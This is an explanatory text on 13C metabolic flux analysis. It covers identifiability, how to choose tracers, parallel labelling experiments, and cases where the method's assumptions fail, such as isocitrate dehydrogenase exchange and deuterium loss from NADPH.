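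The test ignores noise, so fluxes that pass it may still be practically non-identifiable. A researcher therefore needs confidence intervals as well.

The test is also local, because derivatives describe only small changes. In the example with two joined pieces, the derivative of 2a(1 − a) is 0.8 at a = 0.3 and −0.8 at a = 0.7. Neither is zero, so a passes the test at both values. Each value is locally unique because no nearby value fits, but neither is globally unique because both give the same M+1. Measuring M+2 as well would distinguish them, since it is 9% at a = 0.3 and 49% at a = 0.7. The test can also fail when the answer is unique. At a = 0.5 the derivative is zero, yet no other value of a gives 50% M+1. Such failures occur only at special values, so it makes sense to repeat the test at many random flux values.

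### An exchange flux that leaves no trace

Yang and colleagues did this for *B. subtilis* cells that live on glutamate and succinate. They tested 630 experimental designs that used commercially available labelled versions of these nutrients, each at 200 random sets of fluxes. No design determined all the fluxes. The exchange flux of glucose-6-phosphate isomerase, the enzyme that converts glucose 6-phosphate and fructose 6-phosphate into each other, was always undetermined, and in most designs it was the only undetermined flux.

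This is because these cells have to build their sugars from smaller molecules, and fructose 6-phosphate is their only source of glucose 6-phosphate. The two sugars therefore always have the same labelling, and exchange of carbon between them doesn't change the labels. The mass balances still determine the net flux. In cells that eat glucose, the glucose also supplies glucose 6-phosphate, so the two sugars' labelling can differ and the exchange can affect the labels, as it does when sugar goes through the pentose phosphate pathway more than once.

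The rank test suggested that all the other fluxes in the chosen design were identifiable. But although each of the 200 fits was almost perfect, the forward and backward rates of two more enzymes, transketolase and transaldolase, varied with the starting point. The estimates lay along a curve, so each value for one enzyme went with a particular value for the other. The fits correctly recovered the net fluxes of both enzymes and all the other fluxes except the isomerase exchange.

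Yang and colleagues describe this as an infinite number of equally good solutions. However, if the predictions were exactly constant along the curve, their derivatives along it would be zero, and the rank test should have detected this. The predictions probably changed along the curve, but too little to affect the fits. In that case, the two exchange fluxes are identifiable in principle but not in practice. Adding the labelling of sedoheptulose 7-phosphate, the metabolite between the two enzymes, made all four rates recoverable.

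### Proving uniqueness from the equations

Testing random flux values gives strong evidence but not proof, and rounding can hide the difference between zero and a very small number. Two other methods work from the equations themselves.

Van Winden, Heijnen and colleagues (2001), in *A priori analysis of metabolic flux identifiability from 13C-labeling data*, test identifiability with formulas instead of numbers. They describe labelling with cumomers, each of which is the fraction of molecules with heavy atoms at certain positions, whatever the other positions hold. In a two-carbon molecule, for example, the cumomer for carbon 1 includes molecules in which only carbon 1 is heavy and molecules in which both carbons are. Cumomers turn the label balances into a series of linear equations, much as EMUs do. The method first simplifies the network systematically and then applies the implicit function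 theorem, which gives a condition on the derivatives under which a set of equations has only one solution near a given point. The resulting formulas show how identifiability depends on the fluxes, but they quickly become unmanageable as the network grows.

Isermann and Wiechert (2003), in *Metabolic isotopomer labeling systems. Part II*, begin with the best possible data, in which the researcher knows every isotopomer fraction exactly. The balance for a metabolite fed by two routes was

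v1·p + v3·q = (v1 + v3)·m

If p, q and m are all known, this equation is linear in the fluxes. A solvable set of linear equations has either one solution or infinitely many, so a locally unique solution is also globally unique. If a flux is undetermined even when p, q and m are all known, no smaller set of labelling measurements from the same experiment can determine it.

Real experiments measure only some of the fractions. The others become unknowns that multiply the unknown fluxes, so the equations are no longer linear. Isermann and Wiechert offer only a local test for this case, which cannot rule out a second solution far away. They use integer arithmetic in both cases, which avoids rounding and makes the methods practical for large networks. *Identification of optimal measurement sets for complete flux elucidation* searches for the smallest or cheapest set of measurements that gives a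 unique answer.

### Five reactions in *Corynebacterium glutamicum*

*Corynebacterium glutamicum* is a bacterium that industry uses to make amino acids. It has five enzymes that connect the end of glycolysis to the citric acid cycle. Each adds or removes one carbon as carbon dioxide:

| Enzyme | Reaction |
|---|---|
| PEP carboxylase | phosphoenolpyruvate (PEP) → oxaloacetate |
| Pyruvate carboxylase | pyruvate → oxaloacetate |
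| PEP carboxykinase | oxaloacetate → PEP |
| Oxaloacetate decarboxylase | oxaloacetate → pyruvate |
| Malic enzyme | malate → pyruvate |

Their rates matter to manufacturers because lysine and glutamate, two important products, both come from the citric acid cycle. But flux studies had produced inconsistent or imprecise values for them. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Kappelmann, Wiechert and Noack, 2015) explained why by proving that, when all five reactions are active, steady-state labelling cannot determine the full set of rates, even if the researcher knows how much label is at every carbon. Kappelmann's conference abstract, *13C-Metabolic Flux Analysis at Its Limits*, adds that combining experiments with different tracers would not help. The result also applies to other organisms whose cells have no separate compartments.

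Part of the difficulty is that PEP can become oxaloacetate either directly or through pyruvate. Kappelmann, Klein and colleagues (2021), in *Comprehensive Analysis of C. glutamicum Anaplerotic Deletion Mutants Under Defined D-Glucose Conditions*, point out that the two routes have the same overall stoichiometry. Both also keep the three carbons of PEP in order and add one from carbon dioxide. If all pyruvate came from PEP, both routes would give oxaloacetate the same labeling pattern, so the labels could not distinguish them. Some pyruvate comes from oxaloacetate and malate instead, which can make its pattern differ from PEP's, but the rates of the reactions that supply it are also unknown.

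Removing a reaction from the network does not always make the solution for the fluxes unique. Kappelmann explains that it also changes how the label flows, and so what we can infer from the labels about the remaining reactions. Isermann and Wiechert had described a similar paradox, in which simplifying a network loses information. The solution is unique only for certain mutants that lack particular enzymes.

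An earlier experiment seemed to succeed with unmodified enzymes. Researchers fed the bacterium labelled glucose and labelled lactate and measured 58 isotopomers and 15 positional labels. They estimated that pyruvate carboxylase did 91 ± 7% of the carboxylation, the conversion of three-carbon molecules to oxaloacetate. Total carboxylation was about three times what the cells needed for growth, and PEP carboxykinase turned the excess back into PEP.

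This result does not necessarily contradict the proof, which concerns the full set of rates. One ratio may be identifiable even when the full set is not. The lactate may also have helped, because it enters the network at pyruvate and can give pyruvate a different labeling pattern from PEP. But the ± 7% is valid only if the assumed network is right.

*Metabolic responses to pyruvate kinase deletion in lysine producing Corynebacterium glutamicum* describes an attempt to separate just four of the five enzymes. Glucose labelled at carbon 1 gave only the combined rate of carboxylation and the combined rate of the reverse reactions, so the study added a second culture with a mixture of fully labelled and unlabelled glucose. According to the 2015 proof, even this design could not determine the rates if all five enzymes were active.

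The deletion mutants provide some evidence that does not depend on labels. Kappelmann, Klein and colleagues found that cells without PEP carboxylase grew normally as long as they had pyruvate carboxylase, but those without pyruvate carboxylase grew more slowly. They conclude that pyruvate carboxylase probably carries more of the flux in normal cells, which agrees with the lactate experiment. This evidence is indirect, because cells can adapt to the loss of an enzyme. A mutant lacking both carboxylases, a combination researchers had considered lethal on glucose, began to grow after three days or more. It had increased its use of the glyoxylate shunt, a different route to the same metabolites.

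For the same reason, a unique solution for a mutant gives that mutant's fluxes, which may differ from those of the normal strain. Kappelmann (2018), in *Tandem-mass-spectrometry-driven investigation of the anaplerotic reactions in Corynebacterium glutamicum*, reports that flux analysis of even these mutants gave inconsistent results, which led to a new method for measuring which carbon positions carry the label.

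## How the choice of tracer decides what can be learned

One tracer may make it easy to find a flux that another leaves undetermined. For example, glucose labelled at carbons 1 and 2 separates glycolysis from the pentose phosphate pathway, but fully labelled glucose does not. Glucose can be labelled in 64 ways, and researchers have mostly chosen among them by convention or by simulating a few. Crown, Ahn and Antoniewicz (2012), in *Rational design of 13C-labeling experiments for metabolic flux analysis in mammalian cells*, chose tracers with a method that also explains why a tracer works.

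### The ways to assemble lactate

Their model describes HEK-293 cells, a human embryonic kidney line. Measured uptake and secretion rates leave two free fluxes: the oxidative pentose phosphate flux and the flux through pyruvate carboxylase, which turns pyruvate into oxaloacetate. The only labelling measurement is the mass of whole lactate molecules, which have three carbons.

Those carbons can come from several places. Glycolysis makes lactate from carbons 1, 2 and 3 of a glucose molecule or from carbons 4, 5 and 6. The detour removes carbon 1 and joins pieces of different molecules, so its lactate can contain carbons 2 and 3 of one glucose and carbon 2 or carbon 3 of another. Other lactate contains carbon from glutamine or from unlabelled nutrients. In this network there are 156 ways to assemble lactate, and each is an EMU basis vector. The measured pattern is the sum of the patterns that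 these ways would give, weighted by their shares:

lactate pattern = c₁·b₁ + c₂·b₂ + … + c₁₅₆·b₁₅₆

Here b₁ is the pattern produced by the first way of forming lactate, and c₁ is the share of lactate formed that way. The earlier average for one metabolite fed by two routes, m = (1 − f)·p + f·q, is the same formula with two terms.

Each b depends only on the tracer, and each share c depends only on the fluxes. We can therefore calculate how each share responds to a flux, called the coefficient sensitivity, before choosing a tracer. Because the shares always sum to 100%, any increase in some must be matched by a decrease in others, so the sensitivities to any one flux sum to zero.

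### From 64 tracers to two

Crown and colleagues calculated the sensitivities for HEK-293 cells that had been engineered to make pyruvate carboxylase. These are the largest ones for the pentose phosphate flux:

| Carbons that form lactate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 of one glucose | −16.9 |
| 2 and 3 of one glucose, 2 of another | +6.7 |
| 2 and 3 of one glucose, 3 of another | +6.3 |
| 4, 5 and 6 of one glucose | +2.0 |
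| 1 and 2 of one glucose, 1 of another | −1.2 |

When more sugar takes the detour, less lactate contains an intact first half of glucose and more contains rejoined pieces. The instrument can detect this shift only if the two kinds of lactate differ in mass. If they have the same mass, the decrease in one mostly cancels the increase in the other, much as two opposite effects of an intervention can cancel at the output of a neural network.

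A six-digit code is a convenient way to write a tracer, with 1 for a heavy carbon and 0 for an ordinary one. Adding up the four largest sensitivities by mass shows how much of the signal survives with each tracer:

| Tracer | M+0 | M+1 | M+2 | M+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.9 |
| 000001 | −3.9 | +2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110000 | +2.0 | +6.3 | −10.2 | 0 |
| 100000 | +15.0 | −16.9 | 0 | 0 |
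| 011111 | 0 | 0 | −16.9 | +15.0 |

With the tracer 111111, all four kinds of lactate are M+3 and almost nothing is left. With 110000, which the earlier examples used, one kind of rejoined lactate is M+2, like the intact half, and cancels 6.7 of the 16.9.

The selection rules follow from the same reasoning. Lactate from carbons 2, 3 and 2 must differ in mass from lactate from carbons 1, 2 and 3, so carbons 1 and 2 need different labels. Lactate from carbons 2, 3 and 3 must also differ, so carbons 1 and 3 need different labels too. The first three digits must therefore be 100 or 011, which leaves 16 tracers. Lactate from carbons 4, 5 and 6 also becomes more common, so it should have the same mass as lactate from carbons 2, 3 and 2 or 2, 3 and 3. That mass is M+0 for tracers starting with 100 and M+3 for those starting with 011, which leaves only 100000 and 011111.

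Simulated experiments with all 64 glucose tracers and 32 glutamine tracers agreed with the rules. The best was 011111. Its confidence intervals for the pentose phosphate flux were about 20 times narrower than those of 000001 or 111111, and about 2.5 times narrower than those of 100000, even though 100000 looks equally good in the table.

The second free flux probably explains much of that difference. With the 100000 tracer, M+1 lactate falls when either the pentose phosphate flux or the pyruvate carboxylase flux rises, and there is little M+2 or M+3 to help distinguish them, so the Jacobian nearly fails the rank test. With the 011111 tracer, increasing the pentose phosphate flux lowers M+2 and raises M+3, while increasing the pyruvate carboxylase flux tends to lower both.

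### Pyruvate carboxylase and the trouble with glutamine

The sensitivities to the pyruvate carboxylase flux are different. The two main glycolytic ways, from carbons 1 to 3 and from carbons 4 to 6, each have a sensitivity of about −6, while more than 20 other ways gain between 0.3 and 1.0 each. A good tracer should therefore give both halves of glucose the same mass, so that their losses add up, and produce a different mass through the many ways that gain.

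Glucose with heavy atoms at carbons 3 and 4 (001100), written [3,4-13C]glucose, does this. Each half has one heavy atom, so both losses appear in M+1. None of the ways with the larger gains uses either of these carbons, so their lactate is M+0. This is because the two carbons become the end of pyruvate that leaves as carbon dioxide when pyruvate turns into acetyl-CoA, so they do not enter the citric acid cycle by that route. In the simulations, this tracer gave confidence intervals five times narrower than fully labelled glucose did.

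Glutamine tracers did poorly for both fluxes. In this network, no carbon from glutamine can enter the pentose phosphate pathway, which explains the poor results for that flux. The poor results for pyruvate carboxylase are more surprising, because glutamine and this enzyme both supply the citric acid cycle. The two main ways of making lactate from glutamine have sensitivities of only +0.5. Crown and colleagues suggest that other carbon dilutes the label at two points on its way to lactate. But when they simulated measuring a metabolite of the cycle, fully labelled glutamine still gave little information about the pyruvate carboxylase flux.

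Antoniewicz recommends fully labelled glutamine for studying the citric acid cycle and reductive carboxylation, in which cells run part of the cycle backwards to make fat. Glucose tracers are usually better for glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway.

The best tracer also depends on the organism and the measurements. Schellenberger, Zielinski and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting outcomes of steady-state 13C isotope tracing experiments using Monte Carlo sampling*, drew many possible sets of fluxes for an *E. coli* model with 313 reactions, rather than assuming one set in advance. For each reaction, they divided the sets into a high-flux half and a low-flux half, then scored each tracer by how much the predicted labelling differed between the halves. Glucose labelled at carbon 6 was better than glucose labelled at carbon 1 for the pentose phosphate pathway, the reverse of the result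 for lactate in HEK-293 cells. Glucose labelled at carbon 1 was better for the glyoxylate shunt. No tracer scored above the noise for the enzyme pyruvate oxidase.

What can be learned also depends on the instrument. Lee, Malloy and colleagues, in *Assessing the pentose phosphate pathway using [2, 3-13C2]glucose*, gave rats glucose labelled at carbons 2 and 3. Glycolysis turns it into lactate labelled at carbons 1 and 2, while lactate labelled at carbons 2 and 3 comes only from the pentose phosphate pathway. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) can distinguish the two because it detects where the heavy atoms are. A mass spectrometer that weighs only whole lactate molecules could not, because both forms contain two heavy carbons (M+2) and so weigh the same.

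### Several tracers in parallel

The best tracers for the two fluxes in HEK-293 cells follow contradictory rules. The two halves of glucose should have different masses for measuring the pentose phosphate flux, but the same mass for pyruvate carboxylase. A compromise is possible because the first rule preserves only a small sensitivity, the +2.0 for carbons 4 to 6. Glucose labelled at carbons 2, 3, 4 and 6 breaks that rule and several minor rules for pyruvate carboxylase, yet its confidence intervals for pyruvate carboxylase are only about twice as wide as those of [3,4-13C]glucose. Good compromises are harder to find in larger networks, which have more free fluxes. When Crown and colleagues added three reversible reactions to their model, it had six free fluxes, but lactate supplies only three independent fractions. The confidence intervals widened, although the best tracers stayed the same.

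Parallel labelling experiments avoid the compromise. Researchers grow separate cultures of the same cells, give each a different tracer, and fit one set of fluxes to all the data. Nöh and colleagues describe the calculation as copying the network model once per culture and setting the free fluxes equal across the copies.

The cultures must have the same fluxes, so only the label may differ between them. Antoniewicz stresses that every nutrient must have the same concentration in each culture. If one culture had more glutamine, its cells might use their pathways differently, and no single set of fluxes would describe both cultures. The fit would then fail or, worse, give fluxes that neither culture had. The cells must also behave reproducibly from one culture to the next.

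Mixing the tracers in one culture is not equivalent. Suppose there are two unknown fluxes, a and b, and one measured fraction, which depends on them as follows:

tracer A: 0.3·a + 0.1·b

tracer B: 0.1·a + 0.3·b

Two parallel cultures give two equations, which determine both fluxes. With an error of 0.004 in each measurement, each flux has a standard error of 0.016. If a half-and-half mixture averages the two responses, it gives 0.2·a + 0.2·b, which determines only the sum of the fluxes. Diluting the tracer with an equal amount of unlabelled glucose also halves the largest sensitivity of 011111, from −16.9 to −8.5 in M+2, and the other half moves to M+0.

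Parallel cultures can use different tracers, each suited to different fluxes. For the HEK-293 model, running one culture with 011111 and another with 001100 should determine each flux at least as precisely as the better of the two tracers does alone. The interval for the pentose phosphate flux would be at least 2.5 times narrower than with 100000, and the interval for pyruvate carboxylase at least 5 times narrower than with fully labelled glucose. Both of those tracers are common choices. These gains come from simulations and assume that the model is right.

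Crown, Long and Antoniewicz (2016), in *Optimal Tracers for Parallel Labeling Experiments and 13C Metabolic Flux Analysis*, used simulations to score hundreds of labelling schemes for precision and for how well the tracers complement each other, and compared the results with experiments on *E. coli*. Both the simulations and the experiments supported using glucose labelled at carbons 1 and 6 and glucose labelled at carbons 1 and 2.

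*Parallel labeling experiments* are also practical in mammalian cells. *Parallel labeling experiments with [1,2-13C]glucose and [U-13C]glutamine provide new insights into CHO* describes cultures of Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cells, some given glucose labelled at carbons 1 and 2 and others given fully labelled glutamine. Labels in glycolysis settled within 1.5 hours of adding the glucose tracer, and those in the citric acid cycle within 3 hours of adding the glutamine tracer. Fitting the data together gave detailed flux maps for two phases of the culture, which showed that the cells' metabolism changed substantially as growth slowed.

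### What information costs

Nöh and colleagues found that glucose prices ranged from €0.30 per gram unlabelled to €1,293 per gram labelled at carbon 5. Their planned experiment on *Penicillium chrysogenum*, the fungus that makes penicillin, would use about 30 grams of glucose in a quarter-litre culture continuously supplied with fresh medium. At that quantity, the most expensive tracer alone would cost nearly €39,000.

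They did not look for a single best experiment. They searched for Pareto-optimal designs, meaning those for which no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. Here the main trade-off was between cost and an information score that rises as the joint uncertainty of the fluxes shrinks. The designs that could determine all 21 free fluxes in their comparison had these ranges:

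| Instrument | Cost (thousand euros) | Highest information score |
|---|---|---|
| Gas chromatography and mass spectrometry | 1.8–33.9 | 417 |
| Liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry | 1.7–36.7 | 665 |
| Carbon-13 NMR | 3.8–33.1 | 1,867 |
| Liquid chromatography and tandem mass spectrometry | 1.5–17.4 | 6,333 |

Tandem mass spectrometry gave both the highest score and the cheapest design. It breaks molecules apart and weighs the pieces, which shows roughly where the heavy atoms are. With this extra detail, cheaper tracers were enough, and tracers were the largest expense. Adding carbon-13 NMR raised the highest score by 24%, to 7,858, but as much as doubled the cost.

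The ranking depends on choices the researchers made. They fixed 13 of the full model's 34 free fluxes at assumed values because at least one of the four instruments could not determine them, and they calculated the scores for one assumed set of fluxes. When they added two other measures of information, more expensive designs became worthwhile, and for tandem mass spectrometry the top price more than doubled.

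### A third route for glucose

A tracer chosen to separate two routes may fail when there is a third. Antoniewicz describes such a case in CHO cells. When a model's best fit is poor, researchers sometimes add a hypothetical reaction to see whether the fit becomes acceptable. This approach led to the TKTL1 pathway, named after the protein transketolase-like 1. It splits xylulose 5-phosphate, a five-carbon sugar in the pentose phosphate pathway, into the three-carbon molecule GAP and a two-carbon molecule, probably acetate, which cells can turn into acetyl-CoA.

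A better fit alone is limited evidence for a new reaction, since adding a different missing reaction might improve the fit as much. A better fit also does not guarantee a precise estimate of the flux through the new reaction. Glucose labelled at carbons 1 and 2, one of the most widely used tracers, cannot provide a reliable estimate, and neither can several other common tracers.

Following the carbons suggests why. If glucose reaches the new pathway by losing carbon 1, GAP receives carbons 4, 5 and 6, which are all unlabelled with this tracer. The new route therefore adds M+0 to 3-phosphoglycerate, as does recycling through the pentose phosphate detour. We then have to determine three unknowns (two route shares and the amount of recycling) from two independent fractions.

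A mixture of 50% glucose labelled at carbons 4, 5 and 6 and 50% glucose labelled at carbon 1, 2 or 3 solves the problem. With carbon 2 as the second label, a single pass through each route would give these patterns in 3-phosphoglycerate:

| Route | M+0 | M+1 | M+2 | M+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glycolysis | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Pentose phosphate detour | 45% | 20% | 5% | 30% |
| TKTL1 pathway | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

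This mixture works because its two tracers contribute to different mass peaks. Carbons 4, 5 and 6 stay together on all three routes, even after repeated passes, so M+3 shows the share of the product that comes from the lower half of glucose. This share is highest for the TKTL1 pathway, which makes no three-carbon product from the upper half. Antoniewicz reports that such mixtures gave precise flux estimates for all three routes in CHO cells.

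Researchers dispute how much TKTL1 matters in cancer. Mayer, Von Wallbrunn and Vaupel concluded in *Glucose metabolism of malignant cells is not regulated by transketolase-like (TKTL)-1* (2010) that it does not control how cancer cells use glucose. *A key role for transketolase-like 1 in tumor metabolic reprogramming* (2016) reports that silencing the TKTL1 gene in a leukaemia cell line reduced the net pentose phosphate flux by 10%. Silencing it changed the labelling similarly in a colon cancer line, although TKTL1 contributes nothing to total transketolase activity there. Both experiments used glucose labelled at carbons 1 and 2 and measured the labelling of ribose, a five-carbon sugar. The results suggest that TKTL1 affects the pentose phosphate pathway, but they do not measure the flux through the third route.

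## What goes wrong when the assumptions of flux analysis fail

A good tracer and an excellent fit can still give wrong fluxes, because the calculation takes several things about the cells for granted. Antoniewicz lists seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | What researchers can do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolic steady state | Fluxes stay constant during the experiment | Use dynamic flux analysis, which lets fluxes change |
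| Isotopic steady state | Labelling patterns have stopped changing | Use non-stationary analysis, which fits the time course |
| No isotope effect | Enzymes treat heavy and ordinary atoms alike | Include the effect in the model |
| No channelling | Enzymes release their products instead of handing them straight to the next enzyme | Look for signs of it in poor fits or time courses |
| Well-mixed pools | Each metabolite is uniform within its compartment | Divide the pool in the model and measure the parts separately |
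| Uniform cells | All cells in the culture have the same fluxes | Model the groups of cells separately |
| No turnover of large molecules | Cells do not break down fat, protein or glycogen while making more | Add a flux of old, unlabelled material |

The network model is also an assumption, and often the hardest one to check.

### Labels that have not settled

How quickly a metabolite picks up label depends on its turnover time, which is roughly its amount divided by the flux through it. Turnover times inside growing cells are short, so the labelling of most metabolites stops changing within hours. Lactate is the usual exception. Cells release it into the medium but also take it back up, and inside the cell it quickly turns into pyruvate and back. Unlabelled lactate in the medium therefore keeps diluting the label in pyruvate, even while the cells release far more lactate than they take up.

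A small calculation shows how long this can last. Suppose glucose supplies the cell's pyruvate and lactate, treated as one pool, at 400 nanomoles per million cells per hour. Another 400 comes in from the medium, and 800 goes out. The medium starts with 10,000 nanomoles of unlabelled lactate per million cells. If p is the labelled fraction of what glucose supplies, the labelled fraction in the medium after t hours is

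ℓ = p · 400t / (10,000 + 400t)

and the fraction inside the cell is the average of p and ℓ. It starts at 50% of its final value, reaches 71% after 18 hours and 74% after 24, and needs more than nine days to reach 95%. Someone who took the 24-hour reading as final would conclude that about a quarter of the pyruvate came from an unlabelled nutrient.

Antoniewicz recommends measuring labels at two times, such as 18 and 24 hours, and starting with little or no lactate in the medium. In the calculation above, starting with no lactate removes the delay, because all the lactate then comes from the labelled glucose. Labelled glutamine mostly avoids the problem, since it enters metabolism downstream of pyruvate.

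The alternative is to use the changing labels as data. Cheah and Young (2018), in *Isotopically nonstationary metabolic flux analysis (INST-MFA)*, describe how software solves differential equations for the labels over time and adjusts both the fluxes and the amounts of metabolites until the predicted curves match the measured ones. For a single metabolite with amount N, flux F and a source whose labelled fraction is p, the curve is

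m(t) = p · (1 − e^(−Ft/N))

The final labelling is p whatever the flux, so F has to be inferred from the time course rather than from a steady-state measurement. If the pool holds 10 nanomoles and reaches half its final labelling in two minutes, F is about 208 nanomoles per hour. But a pool of 20 nanomoles with twice the flux would give the same curve, so in this simple case the researcher also has to measure the pool size.

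Non-stationary analysis is useful even when waiting for steady state would be easy. A photosynthetic organism that takes all its carbon from carbon dioxide eventually has the same labelled fraction at every carbon of every metabolite, so only the time course can distinguish its fluxes. *Dynamic 13C labeling of fast turnover metabolites for analysis of metabolic fluxes* gives such organisms as an example, and also recommends time courses for studying channelling. If a product gains label faster than the pool it supposedly comes from, some of it must have bypassed that pool.

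Non-stationary analysis still requires constant fluxes. In an ordinary batch culture, fluxes are only approximately constant because cells use up their medium as they grow.

### Label that moves without net flow

Reversible reactions carry label in both directions, so label can reach a metabolite by a route that supplies no net material. This was the central issue in a dispute about how cancer cells make fat.

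Cells make fat from acetyl-CoA, which they usually get by splitting citrate. The citrate can come from glutamine as well as from glucose, the conventional source. Cells convert glutamine to α-ketoglutarate, a five-carbon molecule, and the enzyme isocitrate dehydrogenase can then run backwards and add carbon dioxide to it. If the glutamine is fully labelled, this route produces citrate with five heavy carbons (M+5).

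*Reductive glutamine metabolism by IDH1 mediates lipogenesis under hypoxia* (Metallo, Gameiro and colleagues, 2011) measured how much label reached fat from glutamine labelled at carbon 5, which specifically marks the reverse route. At normal oxygen levels, that route supplied 10 to 25% of the acetyl-CoA used for fat in almost all the cell lines tested. In A549 lung cancer cells at about 1% oxygen, it supplied roughly 80% of the carbon in new fat. The paper concluded that cells short of oxygen rely almost entirely on glutamine to make fat.

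Fan, Kamphorst and colleagues (2013), in *Fatty acid labeling from glutamine in hypoxia*, argued that exchange could explain the labelling. Their flux model showed that the forward reaction, from citrate to α-ketoglutarate, continues in low oxygen and may be faster than the reverse one, in which case the enzyme uses more citrate than it makes. They proposed that the cells compensate by importing fatty acids and making less fat.

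An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

| Reaction | Flux |
|---|---|
| Glucose carbon → citrate | 20 |
| Citrate → α-ketoglutarate | 60 |
| α-Ketoglutarate → citrate | 50 |
| Citrate → fat | 10 |
| Labelled glutamine → α-ketoglutarate | 40 |
| α-Ketoglutarate → rest of the cycle | 50 |

Let a be the M+5 fraction of α-ketoglutarate and c that of citrate. When M+5 citrate turns back into α-ketoglutarate, it loses the unlabelled carbon it had just gained, so all five heavy carbons remain. Ignoring label that travels round the rest of the cycle, the balances are

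100·a = 40·1 + 60·c

70·c = 20·0 + 50·a

The solution is a = 0.7 and c = 0.5. Half the citrate, and so half the acetyl-CoA for fat, carries carbon from glutamine, which means half the carbon atoms in the new fat came from glutamine. But the net flux through isocitrate dehydrogenase is 10 in the forward direction, and glucose supplies enough citrate for all the fat. The glutamine carbon in the fat therefore does not show that the cell needed the reverse reaction to make up a shortage of citrate.

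Metallo and colleagues also reduced the amount of IDH1, the form of the enzyme in the cytosol (the fluid outside the cell's organelles), and found less label from the reverse route. But less enzyme reduces both exchange and net flux, so this result fits both explanations. The cells also grew more slowly, which is better evidence that IDH1 matters to them but still doesn't show the direction of the net flux.

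Fan and colleagues could not exclude a net reverse flux in part of the cell. *Metabolic plasticity maintains proliferation in pyruvate dehydrogenase deficient cells* (2015) later reported one in the cytosol of cells with little pyruvate dehydrogenase, the enzyme that normally turns pyruvate into acetyl-CoA. These cells did not show the expected rise in M+5 citrate.

Lee, Mukha and colleagues tested the question more directly in *Spatial-fluxomics provides a subcellular-compartmentalized view of reductive glutamine metabolism in cancer cells* (2019). They separated the mitochondria of HeLa cells, a human cancer line, from the cytosol within 25 seconds and measured labels in each. Of the three forms of isocitrate dehydrogenase, IDH3, in the mitochondria, ran forwards about as fast as citrate synthase, the enzyme that makes citrate from acetyl-CoA. IDH2, also in the mitochondria, ran backwards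 at about 14% of that rate, and IDH1 ran backwards at about 2%. So the net flux for the whole cell was forwards, as Fan and colleagues had suggested, but IDH1 was still the only net source of citrate in the cytosol.

In this case, exchange hid a net flux. At normal oxygen levels, IDH1 supplied all the net citrate in the cytosol, but citrate moved so quickly between the mitochondria and the cytosol that only about 7% of the acetyl-CoA in the cytosol carried the glutamine label.

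Low oxygen raised the M+5 fraction of citrate sharply, as in the earlier experiments. But the reverse flux through IDH2 fell by more than 55%, and the flux through IDH1 did not change significantly. The M+5 fraction rose because citrate synthase slowed by about 95%. If we count only net fluxes and set the normal citrate synthase flux at 100, the reverse reactions normally supply 16 of every 116 units of citrate, or 14%. In low oxygen they supply about 8 of every 13, or roughly 60%, even though the reverse flux has halved.

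This result conflicts with that of Metallo and colleagues, who reported a larger net flux from glutamine into the fatty acid palmitate in low oxygen. The two groups used different cell lines, which may partly explain the conflict. Lee and colleagues also had to correct for about 10% contamination between the two cell compartments, and they inferred the direction of each reaction partly from thermodynamic estimates with wide error margins. Still, measuring the compartments separately improves on whole-cell labels, and the fall in citrate synthase explains the extra M+5 more simply than a faster reverse reaction does.

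Lee and colleagues did find a large increase in reverse flux in mouse cells without succinate dehydrogenase, an enzyme of the citric acid cycle. In these cells, IDH2 ran backwards about ten times faster than in normal cells, and most of the citrate it made went backwards through citrate synthase too. They checked this by giving labelled citrate to isolated mitochondria. About half the acetyl-CoA in mitochondria from the mutant cells became M+2, as expected if the mitochondria were splitting citrate. Normal mitochondria produced no detectable M+2 acetyl-CoA.

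Researchers still use M+5 citrate as a sign of the reverse pathway, as in *HIF-1α drives distinct aspects of hypoxia-induced glucose metabolism in intestinal epithelial cells* (2026). It is good evidence that the reverse reaction occurs, but without knowing the other fluxes, it does not show whether the reverse reaction makes more citrate than the forward reaction removes, or even whether the reverse reaction has sped up.

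### Why deuterium is harder to use than carbon-13

Carbon tracers cannot distinguish between two versions of an enzyme that move carbon identically but produce different energy carriers, NADPH or NADH. Cells use NADPH to build fat and to protect themselves from oxidative damage. To find out which pathways make NADPH, researchers use deuterium (hydrogen-2) to label the hydrogen that those pathways transfer to it.

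Deuterium has twice the mass of ordinary hydrogen, so enzymes often break a bond to it noticeably more slowly. Carbon-13 is only about 8% heavier than carbon-12, and Antoniewicz describes this kinetic isotope effect as substantial for deuterium but negligible for carbon-13. The effect matters most where pathways branch. Suppose 20% of a cell's sugar enters a pathway whose first enzyme handles the deuterated form at half speed. Only 11% of the deuterated sugar then takes that pathway, and an analyst who ignored the effect would report that figure instead of 20%. If a carbon-13 label slowed the enzyme by 1%, the estimate would be 19.8%.

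Deuterium can also be lost to water. *Chemical Basis for Deuterium Labeling of Fat and NADPH* (2017) explains why earlier experiments had failed to account for about half of the hydrogen that NADPH carries. NADPH does not swap this hydrogen with water on its own, but flavin enzymes, a large family that handles electrons, make the swap happen quickly. They move the hydrogen from a stable bond in NADPH to a looser one in their flavin group, where it can trade places with hydrogen from water. The swap is efficient enough that *Stereoselective hydrogen isotope exchange on nicotinamide cofactors through flavoenzyme microscopic reversibility* (2026) uses it to make deuterated NADPH from heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen.

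If a fraction x of the label is lost this way, dividing the measured label by 1 − x corrects for the loss. With x = 0.5, a reading of 10% becomes 20%. Researchers estimate x by putting cells in heavy water and measuring how much deuterium NADPH picks up.

*Limitations of Deuterium-Labelled Substrates for Quantifying NADPH Metabolism* (Smith, McCullagh and colleagues, 2019) showed how deuterium tracing of NADPH can fail. In a test tube with deuterated glucose, the first enzyme of the pentose phosphate pathway labelled about 95% of the NADPH. Adding a flavin enzyme reduced the labelling to zero. In cultured cells of the plant *Arabidopsis*, deuterated glucose produced no detectable label at the relevant position in NADPH, and blocking the pathway with a drug made no difference.

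The pathway could still have been active. If it made 40% of the NADPH, a figure Smith and colleagues used in simulations, the tracer would label only half of that, because the pathway makes two molecules of NADPH from each glucose, each with hydrogen from a different carbon. Only 43% of the glucose 6-phosphate in the cells carried the label, so at most 8.6% of all the NADPH could carry it. If more than about 81% of that label were lost to water, the rest would fall below the instrument's error of 1.6 percentage points.

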